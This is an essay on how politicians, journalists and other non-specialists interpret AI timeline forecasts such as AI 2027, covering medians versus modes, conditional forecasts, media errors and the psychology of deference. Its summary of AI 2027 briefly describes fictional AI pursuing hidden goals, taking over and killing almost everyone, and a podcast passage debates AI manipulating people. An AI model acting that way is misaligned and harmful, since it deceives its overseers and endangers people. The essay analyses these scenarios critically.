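# How non-specialists judge AI timeline forecasts, and when they should defer to the authors

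## Timeline forecasts and the reader who cannot check them

An AI timeline forecast is a claim about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It can be a single date, a range of dates or a probability for each coming year. People with technical knowledge of AI make most of these forecasts, and politicians, officials, journalists and voters read them. Most of those readers are non-specialists, who cannot assess a forecast's technical grounds however able they are in other fields.

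Readers who cannot check a timeline forecast cannot easily ignore it either, because a government that expects AI to do most office work by 2028 has reason to pass different laws from one that expects it around 2050. Readers who seek a second opinion will find that qualified people disagree. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to take over AI research from humans would probably arrive in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Eight days later, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of such AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the researcher Tadepalli (2026) rejected the group's larger conclusion, although his earlier explainer had largely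 confirmed its main piece of evidence.

Before asking which of these people to believe, a reader has to know what each of them is forecasting, and that takes some vocabulary.

### The kinds of forecast

General readers encounter five kinds of forecast. In a researcher survey, the organisers ask many AI researchers the same questions and report the median answer and the spread. In a forecasting panel, the organisers pool probabilities from people with a good forecasting record, or from whoever signs up to a site such as Metaculus.

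To build a quantitative model, forecasters pick a trend they can measure, decide what value would count as the milestone, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a very crude example. Leading AI companies then had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight, but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

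Scenario writers choose assumptions about the main forces at work and then tell a story in which those assumptions hold. Staff at the European think tank CFG, for instance, began by listing 25 parameters that might shape the course of AI, which they arrived at through several rounds of structured discussion. Company leaders usually make their statements in interviews or essays and publish little or none of their working. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's running log of such statements, includes one from October 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put human-level AI two to three years away.

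### What is supposed to arrive

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the best-known milestone and the least exact. It means AI about as good as people at most mental work, but each forecaster fills in the details. In one forecast quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the threshold was AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In November 2023, Kokotajlo gave a date for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Two forecasters can therefore give different dates for "AGI" even if they disagree only about what the term means.

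The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Under the definition in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a bigger step, because research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running. Under the November 2026 definition, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) defined this milestone a little differently, as AI that matches the best human AI researcher while working faster and costing little enough for a company to run many copies. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group means TED-AI when it plots its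 dates for "AGI".

The time between milestones is itself a forecast. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's main forecasters, forecast one year between a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder) and AGI. Others think the gap could be long. Tadepalli notes that people who expect AGI late usually dispute this step, because progress outside AI research may have to wait for data that is slow to collect. So a headline that AI will automate coding by 2028 does not contradict one that puts AGI in 2035.

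Some people use "timelines" to mean the time until an event other than AI reaching a certain level of ability. Mowshowitz lists events they may mean, including visible effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

### Medians, modes and spread

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the coming years and, often, "never". Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The most likely single year, called the modal year, is 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have been reached. The probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030.

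The mode and the median can both accurately summarize the same belief. A forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year while thinking it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive in that year. A reader who sees the mode in one article and the median in the next may think the forecaster has pushed the date back by three years, even though the forecast has not changed. AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in January 2026 largely to correct this mistake, which several newspapers had made.

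A median also hides how wide the distribution is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave the dates by which they thought the Automated Coder was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to arrive. Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, and Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Kokotajlo and Lifland are five months apart on the 10% date and forty years apart on the 90% date. They largely agree about how soon it could happen but disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't happen soon. An official deciding whether to prepare for 2027 may not need to settle that disagreement.

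### Adjustments and conditions

Forecasters may not believe the date their own quantitative model gives. Their all-things-considered forecast also allows for what the model does not cover. The model behind Lifland's April 2025 forecast gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he said 2030 because the model might contain mistakes or miss something important. In January 2026, he put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, since the model left out AI's effect on computer chip production and the wider economy.

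Sometimes forecasters adjust a model's output simply out of modesty. In August 2026, Halstead's run of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, he found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are the part of a forecast that a reader is least able to check. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo, outside the model's explicit settings, was one of "vibes". Looking at coding agents, Kokotajlo has the intuition that they lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer.

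Since August 2026 the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government, for instance, stepping in to slow it. Before that, the group's supplementary materials implied that its members had allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them were in practice assuming there would be none.

A reader who wants to know what will happen has to account for the chance that a forecast's condition fails. If a forecaster gives 60% to some milestone by the end of 2027, provided nobody slows down, and the reader sees a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to rule that out, the reader's own figure should be 45%. This adjustment matters more than usual here because Lifland and colleagues want the condition to fail. Their November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if they get a pause, nobody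 will find out whether the forecast was right.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, brought most of these difficulties to a wide public. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that he, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time. Romeo Dean worked part-time and wrote the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

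The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Through 2026 its AI gets better at coding and starts to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 the AI comes close to automating coding, and China steals the model. Over the rest of 2027 each version of the AI speeds up work on the next. The AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) in about a year. Staff notice signs that the AI is pursuing goals of its own, somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

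The scenario has two endings. If the company keeps racing, AI is effectively running the world by 2030 and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, the American AI turns out to be on humanity's side, though its makers never had time to confirm this.

Technical supplements accompany the story, with forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress after coding is automated), AI goals and security. For computing power, the authors more or less made the forecast first and then wrote the story to fit. Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning rather than set the story's dates, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

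When work on *AI 2027* began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and it was close to the most likely year for the rest of the team. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things move faster than in about four-fifths of the futures the team had in mind. The details are less likely still. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. The authors knew that a story this detailed would be wrong in most of its particulars.

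### How the authors' dates have moved

Both men had been changing their forecasts for years before that. According to the group's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of 2020. It reached 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there until February 2025. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. Two of the early figures are uncertain, because the 2070 is a guess from Kokotajlo's answer to a single Metaculus question and the 2030 comes from a remark about a "point of no return", which is a different milestone from AGI.

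After publication, the forecast dates moved later. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and Lifland had by then corrected errors in the timelines model. In 2026 the dates moved earlier. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes the same swing among AI experts generally, from gloom about unreliable AI agents in October 2025 to astonishment at new coding agents within two months. The AI Futures Project similarly attributed its April 2026 revision to coding agents improving faster than it expected.

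| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI (AGI) | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| TED-AI (AGI) | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| TED-AI (AGI) | April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

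The shift from December 2030 to late 2029 in the Kokotajlo column reflects only a change of milestone, though readers could mistake it for a change of mind. The August figures are also explicitly conditional on full speed, so they may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The November 2026 update, Q3.5, shifted the forecasts further than any of these, less than three months after the previous update. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November all the authors thought it likely to arrive during 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their methods gave different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher: a median of February 2027 from one version of their model, July or September 2027 from a simpler extrapolation,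 and mid-2028 from a projection based on employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

The biggest cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The AI 2027 story does not reach that pace until about April 2027, five months later. Even in the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts, the chance of reaching that speed by November was less than 4%.

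Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a published curve supports the 1.9, but that outsiders depend much more on METR's judgement of documents they cannot see for the 80%, and so for the 1.7.

This is a problem for specialists as well. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic has very likely also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, and that this, rather than AI, would explain much of the acceleration. It is a good objection, and few non-specialists would have thought of it. But the public version of the report omits the figures on Anthropic's key research inputs, so Tadepalli cannot check whether the objection is right either.

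## How policymakers and commentators have responded

Politicians and commentators who discuss a timeline forecast seldom try to check the technical part. Usually they test the forecast against something they already know about, such as how long it takes to get a building approved, or they accept someone else's date and move on to their own subject. Either habit can be sensible, but it can also leave a reader with a firm opinion that has little to do with how good the forecast is.

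### Vance and *AI 2027*

JD Vance, the US vice president, is the most powerful known reader of *AI 2027*. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in May 2025 for the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat's previous guest was Kokotajlo, whom he described to Vance as prophesying imminent doom.

Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would bring an economic revolution while Vance was in office. Vance replied that people in the 1970s predicted hundreds of thousands of bank tellers would lose their jobs, but that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine arrived, and they do more productive work. Douthat said this was a prediction of fairly slow change, and Vance agreed. Vance worried more about nearly everything outside the economy, including teenagers growing attached to chatbots, bank accounts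 that nobody can keep secure, and AI disrupting communications in space. He then told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Vance didn't say whether he believed the forecast's dates, and Douthat didn't ask. Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. He added that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

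Vance's bank teller example is hard to reconcile with the paper's dates, because in its scenario AI takes over coding and then other jobs within his term of office. He may have thought the dates were wrong, or he may have just been giving his usual answer about jobs, since he introduced the bank teller as the example he always gives. He had read the forecast and counted it among his reasons to worry, but he still expected slow economic change.

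Vance's answer about China started an argument over what readers take from the scenario. Its authors meant it as a warning about losing control of AI, and Kokotajlo had told Douthat that it was "not a recommendation". Critics replied that the authors' intentions matter less than the story they published, in which a Chinese rival steals the leading model and the race with China drives almost every decision. They argued that many readers, including Vance, took it as a warning about China. Others thought Vance's answer was a success because he treated a pause as an open question. In their view, he would have brought up China whatever he had read, since officials in Washington have treated new technologies as contests with China for over a decade.

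The exchange is weak evidence for either side. Douthat's question had already mentioned both the pause and the arms race, so Vance did not raise either one himself. Vance also had an unusual reason to be interested in the story, because its vice president resembles him and, in one version, comfortably wins the 2028 election.

Reading a forecast does not commit anyone to acting on it. Some of the scenario's admirers acknowledged this at the time, saying the test was whether Vance and his colleagues would change their priorities. A year later Pope Leo published an encyclical full of warnings about AI, which was more or less the leadership Vance had asked for. Vance said that what he had read of it "sounds very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026). In June 2026 The Atlantic's profile *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear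 how his thinking might turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on jobs.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias criticised Vance's answers on different grounds in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. He gave Vance credit for engaging with AI at all, which he thought Donald Trump and most Democrats were not doing. But he pointed out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. People who predicted this decline in the 1970s were right that it would happen, but decades off on the timing. Yglesias concluded that the timing of such changes is hard to predict. This is as much a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow change as of fast change.

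Yglesias thought it possible that AI would overshadow most other political issues by 2028. In that case, he proposed taxing pollution and traffic congestion and loosening the rules on building. He admitted that he had favoured the same policies ten or fifteen years earlier. This suggests that the forecast had little influence on his proposals, though they may still be good policies.

### Douthat, Silver and Konnikova

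Douthat's first reaction was probably common. In Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, he told Kokotajlo that he had read the scenario quickly, spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts, and then set it aside because he had a job and a lot of children. He said he was sceptical "not of the ultimate scenario, per se, but of the timeline", because of his experience writing about subjects like zoning. Even if a superintelligence designs the perfect factory for robot plumbers, he argued, somebody still has to find the land and arrange the supply chains. He would bet on five to ten years between the design and a world with plenty of such factories.

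Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected things to go much faster. In his account, AI advisers show the president that the economy could be transformed in one year if the government removes the rules, or in ten if it doesn't. The president agrees because China is racing too, and companies build in special zones with no red tape. Kokotajlo based his estimate of building speed on the Second World War, when American firms took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories. He thought that managers better than any human might convert them into robot factories in six months to a year.

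Most of this argument is about how presidents and planning authorities behave, which Douthat can judge at least as well as Kokotajlo can. It also concerns a late part of the story. Even if Douthat is entirely right about the factories, the date of automated coding need not change, because coding needs no new land. If he is right, people would have more time to notice a problem before AI could do without them, which matters a great deal for the ending. But someone who hears that a well-informed columnist doubts "the timeline" may wrongly conclude that he doubts the dates in the title.

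A month earlier, the election forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova had devoted a podcast episode, *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), to the scenario. They began with who the authors were and what they had got right before, and Silver said that this record was "certainly worth something". He also disclosed that the authors had asked him for comments on a draft about two months earlier. He correctly described the forecast as a modal scenario, which few later reporters did.

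Silver's main complaint was that the scenario had no politics in it. He thought its fictional president bore no resemblance to Donald Trump. He also argued that American government is slow and often dysfunctional, and that a process with five necessary steps moves only as fast as the slowest one. He found the account of the years up to 2026 convincing but disagreed with what came after. He said he would bet money against swarms of tiny robots, or computers running copies of human brains, arriving on the scenario's schedule. He might start to give such things more of a chance if the schedule were twice as long.

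Silver also distrusted extrapolation. He said that anyone looking at a chart of Japan's output in the 1980s might have concluded that Japan would take over the world, but that growth then more or less stopped for forty years. Konnikova cited the old predictions of runaway population growth as another example. These are good reminders that curves bend, but they don't help a reader decide which ones will bend or when, and Silver conceded that nobody can tell until later. If METR's October 2026 estimate is right, the AI curve has since bent upwards.

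In a round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, its authors answered several objections of this kind. They accepted that a market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest could delay everything. If each has a 30% chance, each will probably not happen, so a story that follows the most likely course at each step will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the forecaster should expect at least one. The authors gave this as one reason their median was later than the year in their title. It is a decent answer to Silver, although readers who see only the story can't tell that it leaves out likely delays on purpose.

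Silver wondered whether Trump's tariffs might slow AI down. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated they could add 15% to 17% to the cost of a cutting-edge data centre. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. At that rate, computing power grows by 17% in about six weeks.

Steve Newman put a more technical version of Silver's point about the slowest step to the authors. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a job can never go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it cannot be sped up. Newman reckoned that the scenario needs AI research to go about 250 times faster, so a single step that could not be sped up enough would prevent it. The authors endorsed the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that once AI is better than the best human researchers at every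 part of the job, no slow human step remains, and the only serious candidate for a bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Silver's common sense led him to the right question, but answering it requires knowing how much a brilliant researcher can do with a fixed supply of chips, which neither he nor his listeners knew.

Silver and Konnikova disagreed most about whether AI could manipulate people. Silver thought people would discount whatever an AI told them, as a good poker player ignores a chatty opponent. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, replied that the best of them never seem to be persuading anyone, and that their victims often refuse to believe afterwards that they were conned. Much of the conversation went to this question, which was the part the hosts understood best. The authors enjoyed the argument but said that their overall forecast would be the same if AI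 turned out to be bad at manipulation.

### Von der Leyen and human reasoning

At the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described the state of expert opinion quite well when she said that she did not know how close machines that can reason were, and that some people said five years and others disagreed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023).

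By May 2025 the President of the European Commission had stopped mentioning the disagreement. In a speech at the EU's annual budget conference, she said that when the current budget was negotiated, AI was not expected to approach human reasoning until about 2050, but "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* also reproduces what she said next, which was that nobody can tell where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget period, so the budget must be able to respond fast. That argument would work just as well, and arguably better, if nobody had any idea when AI would approach human reasoning.

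The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind von der Leyen's statement. After what the campaigners called a lengthy process, the Commission gave them statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports this disclosure and the open letter that followed on 10 November 2025. In the letter, reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' claims as marketing, driven by profit and ideology. They asked her to withdraw the statement and seek impartial scientific evidence. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports 73 signatories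 on the first day and more than 200 a week later. Shrishak and Birhane both work on AI accountability and helped to write the letter.

The Commission did not withdraw the statement or fully defend it. A spokesperson told Ireland's public broadcaster, in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This position is much better than the one in the speech, and the Commission could have taken it in May.

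Von der Leyen said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and part of the quarrel was about that verb. It is so vague that it is hard to say what would make her claim wrong, and readers who wanted a definite claim supplied their own. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning. So did a columnist at TechCentral.ie, who also thought the six-month-old speech was from the previous week. The headline on Combs's article mentions superintelligence, which was not in her sentence.

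The half of her sentence about the past is fairly accurate. "Around 2050" is a fair account of what well-informed people thought when the EU settled its current budget in 2020, including some who later became known for predicting very early dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2050 at the start of that year, and Lifland's was 2060 the year after.

Whether the other half holds up at the end of 2026 again depends on the verb. If she meant human-level AI across the board, it has not arrived. Even the AI Futures Project's very bullish November update still placed AI that matches top experts at virtually everything in the future. If she meant that AI would get close to human reasoning, the evidence is more favorable to her. By late 2025 AI was already performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, although it could not reliably run a small vending machine business.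 METR estimates that models at one leading company have since been improving nearly twice as fast. The signatories' description of the claim as "inaccurate" has therefore become harder to defend. They also called it "unscientific" because of how the Commission arrived at it. The events of 2026 don't affect that criticism, since a person can get a good forecast from a bad source.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND Europe and the think tank CFG, was published a month after the letter. It reviews about 300 documents, compares surveys, forecasting sites and quantitative models, and examines whether limits on chips, data or new algorithms would make early dates implausible. It gives 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, as the plausible window for AGI, with substantial uncertainty. It also concludes that Europe is unprepared and that the Commission's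 president should order a report on how to prepare. Von der Leyen could have based her argument for a flexible budget on this kind of evidence, which is a better source than quotes from chief executives.

Negele and colleagues open their report with the Commission president's sentence, as a sign that senior politicians now expect AI to approach human level soon. They don't use it as evidence that AI will get there, and they say they will scrutinise such claims. Still, a less careful reader who meets the same expectation from three company heads, the Commission president and a think-tank report may count five sources for the date, when only the three company heads are sources for it.

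Relying on academic research instead of company leaders doesn't guarantee a better result. Another member of the Commission, Ekaterina Zaharieva, apparently used a figure from a study on AI and scientific discovery in a speech after MIT had disowned the study. When Science|Business asked, a spokesperson did not deny that the study was her source. The study had reported that researchers using AI discovered 44% more materials, but MIT said it had no confidence in where the data came from. Checking whether the work still stood would have taken her staff a few minutes and no technical knowledge.

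Other politicians have not relied on dates. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, declared in a speech that machines now surpass humans in intelligence. Shrishak and Birhane criticise the speech for offering no evidence and for endorsing Huang. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. Such a bill can apply whenever the technology arrives, but it still depends on definitions. In the summary in Axios' *AI+ Government*, superintelligence includes any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most forecasters would call that AGI and expect it earlier than superintelligence.

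### Headlines about a delay

In January 2026, after Kokotajlo's group released a new quantitative model, several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast of an AI catastrophe. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long was left. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of three errors in the coverage and the outlets that had made each one.

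Reporters at the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that AI 2027's authors had been confident that some milestone, such as AGI, would arrive in 2027. The authors were never confident of this, and 2027 was only Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he considered most likely.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror then compared that old modal year with a date from the new model, as if both were the same kind of number. The Post also compared the old mode with a median that Kokotajlo had given on social media.

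The model's date was the result of setting every input to its median value. This is not the same as the median date, and the two can be quite different, though a reporter would have had little reason to suspect it. Suppose a milestone has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so a model with its inputs at their medians gives 4 years in total. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is 10 years.

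The same four newspapers also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The group's website let visitors adjust the model's inputs, and it showed Lifland's by default. The group disclosed this in a note at the top left, but Kokotajlo is much better known, and the reporters mistook the displayed dates for his.

The mistakes add up because each makes the change look bigger. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Anyone who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new median of January 2035 would have reported a delay of eight years, more than twice what either man had announced.

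The authors accept part of the blame, admitting that they had not shown their old medians or their new modal years prominently and that other readers had also been confused. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the website. Their choice of title surely did more damage than either of these failings, and so did the way people naturally talk. Early in his interview with Douthat, Kokotajlo said that the future was hard to predict and that his guess was now closer to 2028. A few minutes later he said "we predict" that AI would be able to automate software engineers' jobs in early 2027. Both statements are easy to understand in context, but the second is more likely to become a headline.

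By November 2026 the headlines had reversed. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. "As soon as" refers to the early end of a forecast, whereas "delays" in January had seemed to refer to the middle. Someone who followed AI only through headlines would have seen doom postponed and then brought forward within a year. They could not have known how much of the change came from the forecasts and how much from which number was reported.

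### How people take advice

Psychologists have studied how people use other people's estimates, mostly with questions much more ordinary than the date of AGI. They usually find that people move towards the adviser's estimate, but not very far. In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), people shifted their estimates about 20% to 30% of the way. A reader who expects AGI in 2045, sees a forecast of 2030 and moves a quarter of the distance will end up at about 2041. Most participants in such experiments had no good reason to think they knew better than the adviser. People do give more weight to advisers who seem to be experts, so a respected AI researcher should shift readers' estimates further, though Vance's bank-teller example suggests that existing opinions can be hard to change.

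People also like precise answers, sometimes more than correct ones. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between estimates of different widths. When the United Nations had 159 member countries, most people preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300" as an estimate of that number, although only the second range contains it. They wanted useful information, and the wider range gave them almost none. Lifland's August 2026 range for the Automated Coder, from June 2027 to October 2070, has the same problem. It may honestly reflect what he knows, but its width helps explain why "2027" reached more people.

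In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the probability that each of several shares would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched his record, while the other gave probabilities more extreme than his record justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

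Admitting uncertainty does not always count against a forecaster. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants had to predict uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. Participants rated advisers lower for saying that they were "not sure", but not for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. If this carries over to AI, Kokotajlo would lose little by saying "a 50% chance by the end of 2030" wherever he might have said "2027", and reporters would have the right number to copy. It may not carry over completely, because people who bet on a match find out that evening who was right, while AI timeline forecasts can take years to check.

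Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants formed opinions of an adviser quickly, and lowered them after bad advice more readily than they raised them after good advice. A newspaper story about a delay that was mostly a mix-up between two kinds of number could therefore do lasting harm to the AI 2027 authors' reputations, and a correction on their own blog would probably not undo it.

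## What deferring means, and the argument for it

People defer when they move their belief towards a claim because of who makes it, rather than because they have assessed the grounds for it. They can move slightly or all the way. People who discuss AI timelines use the word loosely, as Aaron Mai pointed out in a comment on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Some mean that they have adopted a forecaster's probability as their own, some that they have moved towards it, and some that they have counted it as evidence for the claim. The difference matters when the reader is more confident than the forecaster. A reader who thinks AGI by 2035 is 95% likely becomes less confident by adopting a forecaster's 80%, even though the forecaster also thinks it is likely.

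### Arguments, trust and action

Being persuaded by an argument is different from deferring to its author, but a reader can do both while reading the same page. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm how soon revenue would reach $100 trillion at the growth rate assumed in the AI Futures Project's revenue extrapolation. Readers who do so believe that step because of the arithmetic. But most readers who also accept the group's view that the extrapolation deserves some weight do so because the group seems to know about such things.

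People are bad at noticing whether they deferred or were persuaded by the reasons. Emrik, another commenter on Clarke's post, argued that someone who hears a date backed by technical reasons may think the reasons changed their mind, when they only provided an excuse to defer. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". The person offering the reasons also may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. Some early readers of AI 2027's timelines model probably deferred without realizing it. Lifland later corrected errors in the model, and readers who had found it convincing without noticing those errors were probably relying on Lifland more than on the model.

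A review of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes her view that a reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed something else, the follower would have had a reason to believe that instead. This suggests a rough test for a reader who accepts a median forecast of 2028. He can ask whether an equally fluent case for 2045, by the same author, would also have persuaded him. If it would have, and he could not have said what was wrong with it, he is deferring.

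Trusting a person is a broader attitude than deferring to them. Someone can be sure that Kokotajlo is honest without giving his dates any weight. Conversely, a person who distrusts chief executives in general may still believe one who says how many chips his company has ordered.

People can also act on a forecast without believing it, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. Suppose a ministry can draw up a plan for €1 million that would save it €20 million if AI automated most office work by 2028. The expected savings exceed the cost at any probability above 5%, so an official who thinks this unlikely can still approve the plan. Believing a forecast doesn't commit a reader to its authors' advice either. A reader could accept Lifland and colleagues' dates and still oppose the pause they want, because that choice also depends on the reader's values.

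### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with an expert's opinion. According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, it should replace their own reasons. She calls this pre-emption, and adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows he is late, but he does not weigh that against the law. Similarly, a woman who accepted someone as an authority on AI would set aside her own thoughts about when AGI is coming. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the woman conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

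Raz's argument for pre-emption is about error rates. Lackey (2018) quotes it at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it. Suppose an expert gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a reader gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the expert will be right on 32 of those. The reader will get 80 questions right if she always follows the expert, but only 70 if she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, picked more or less at random.

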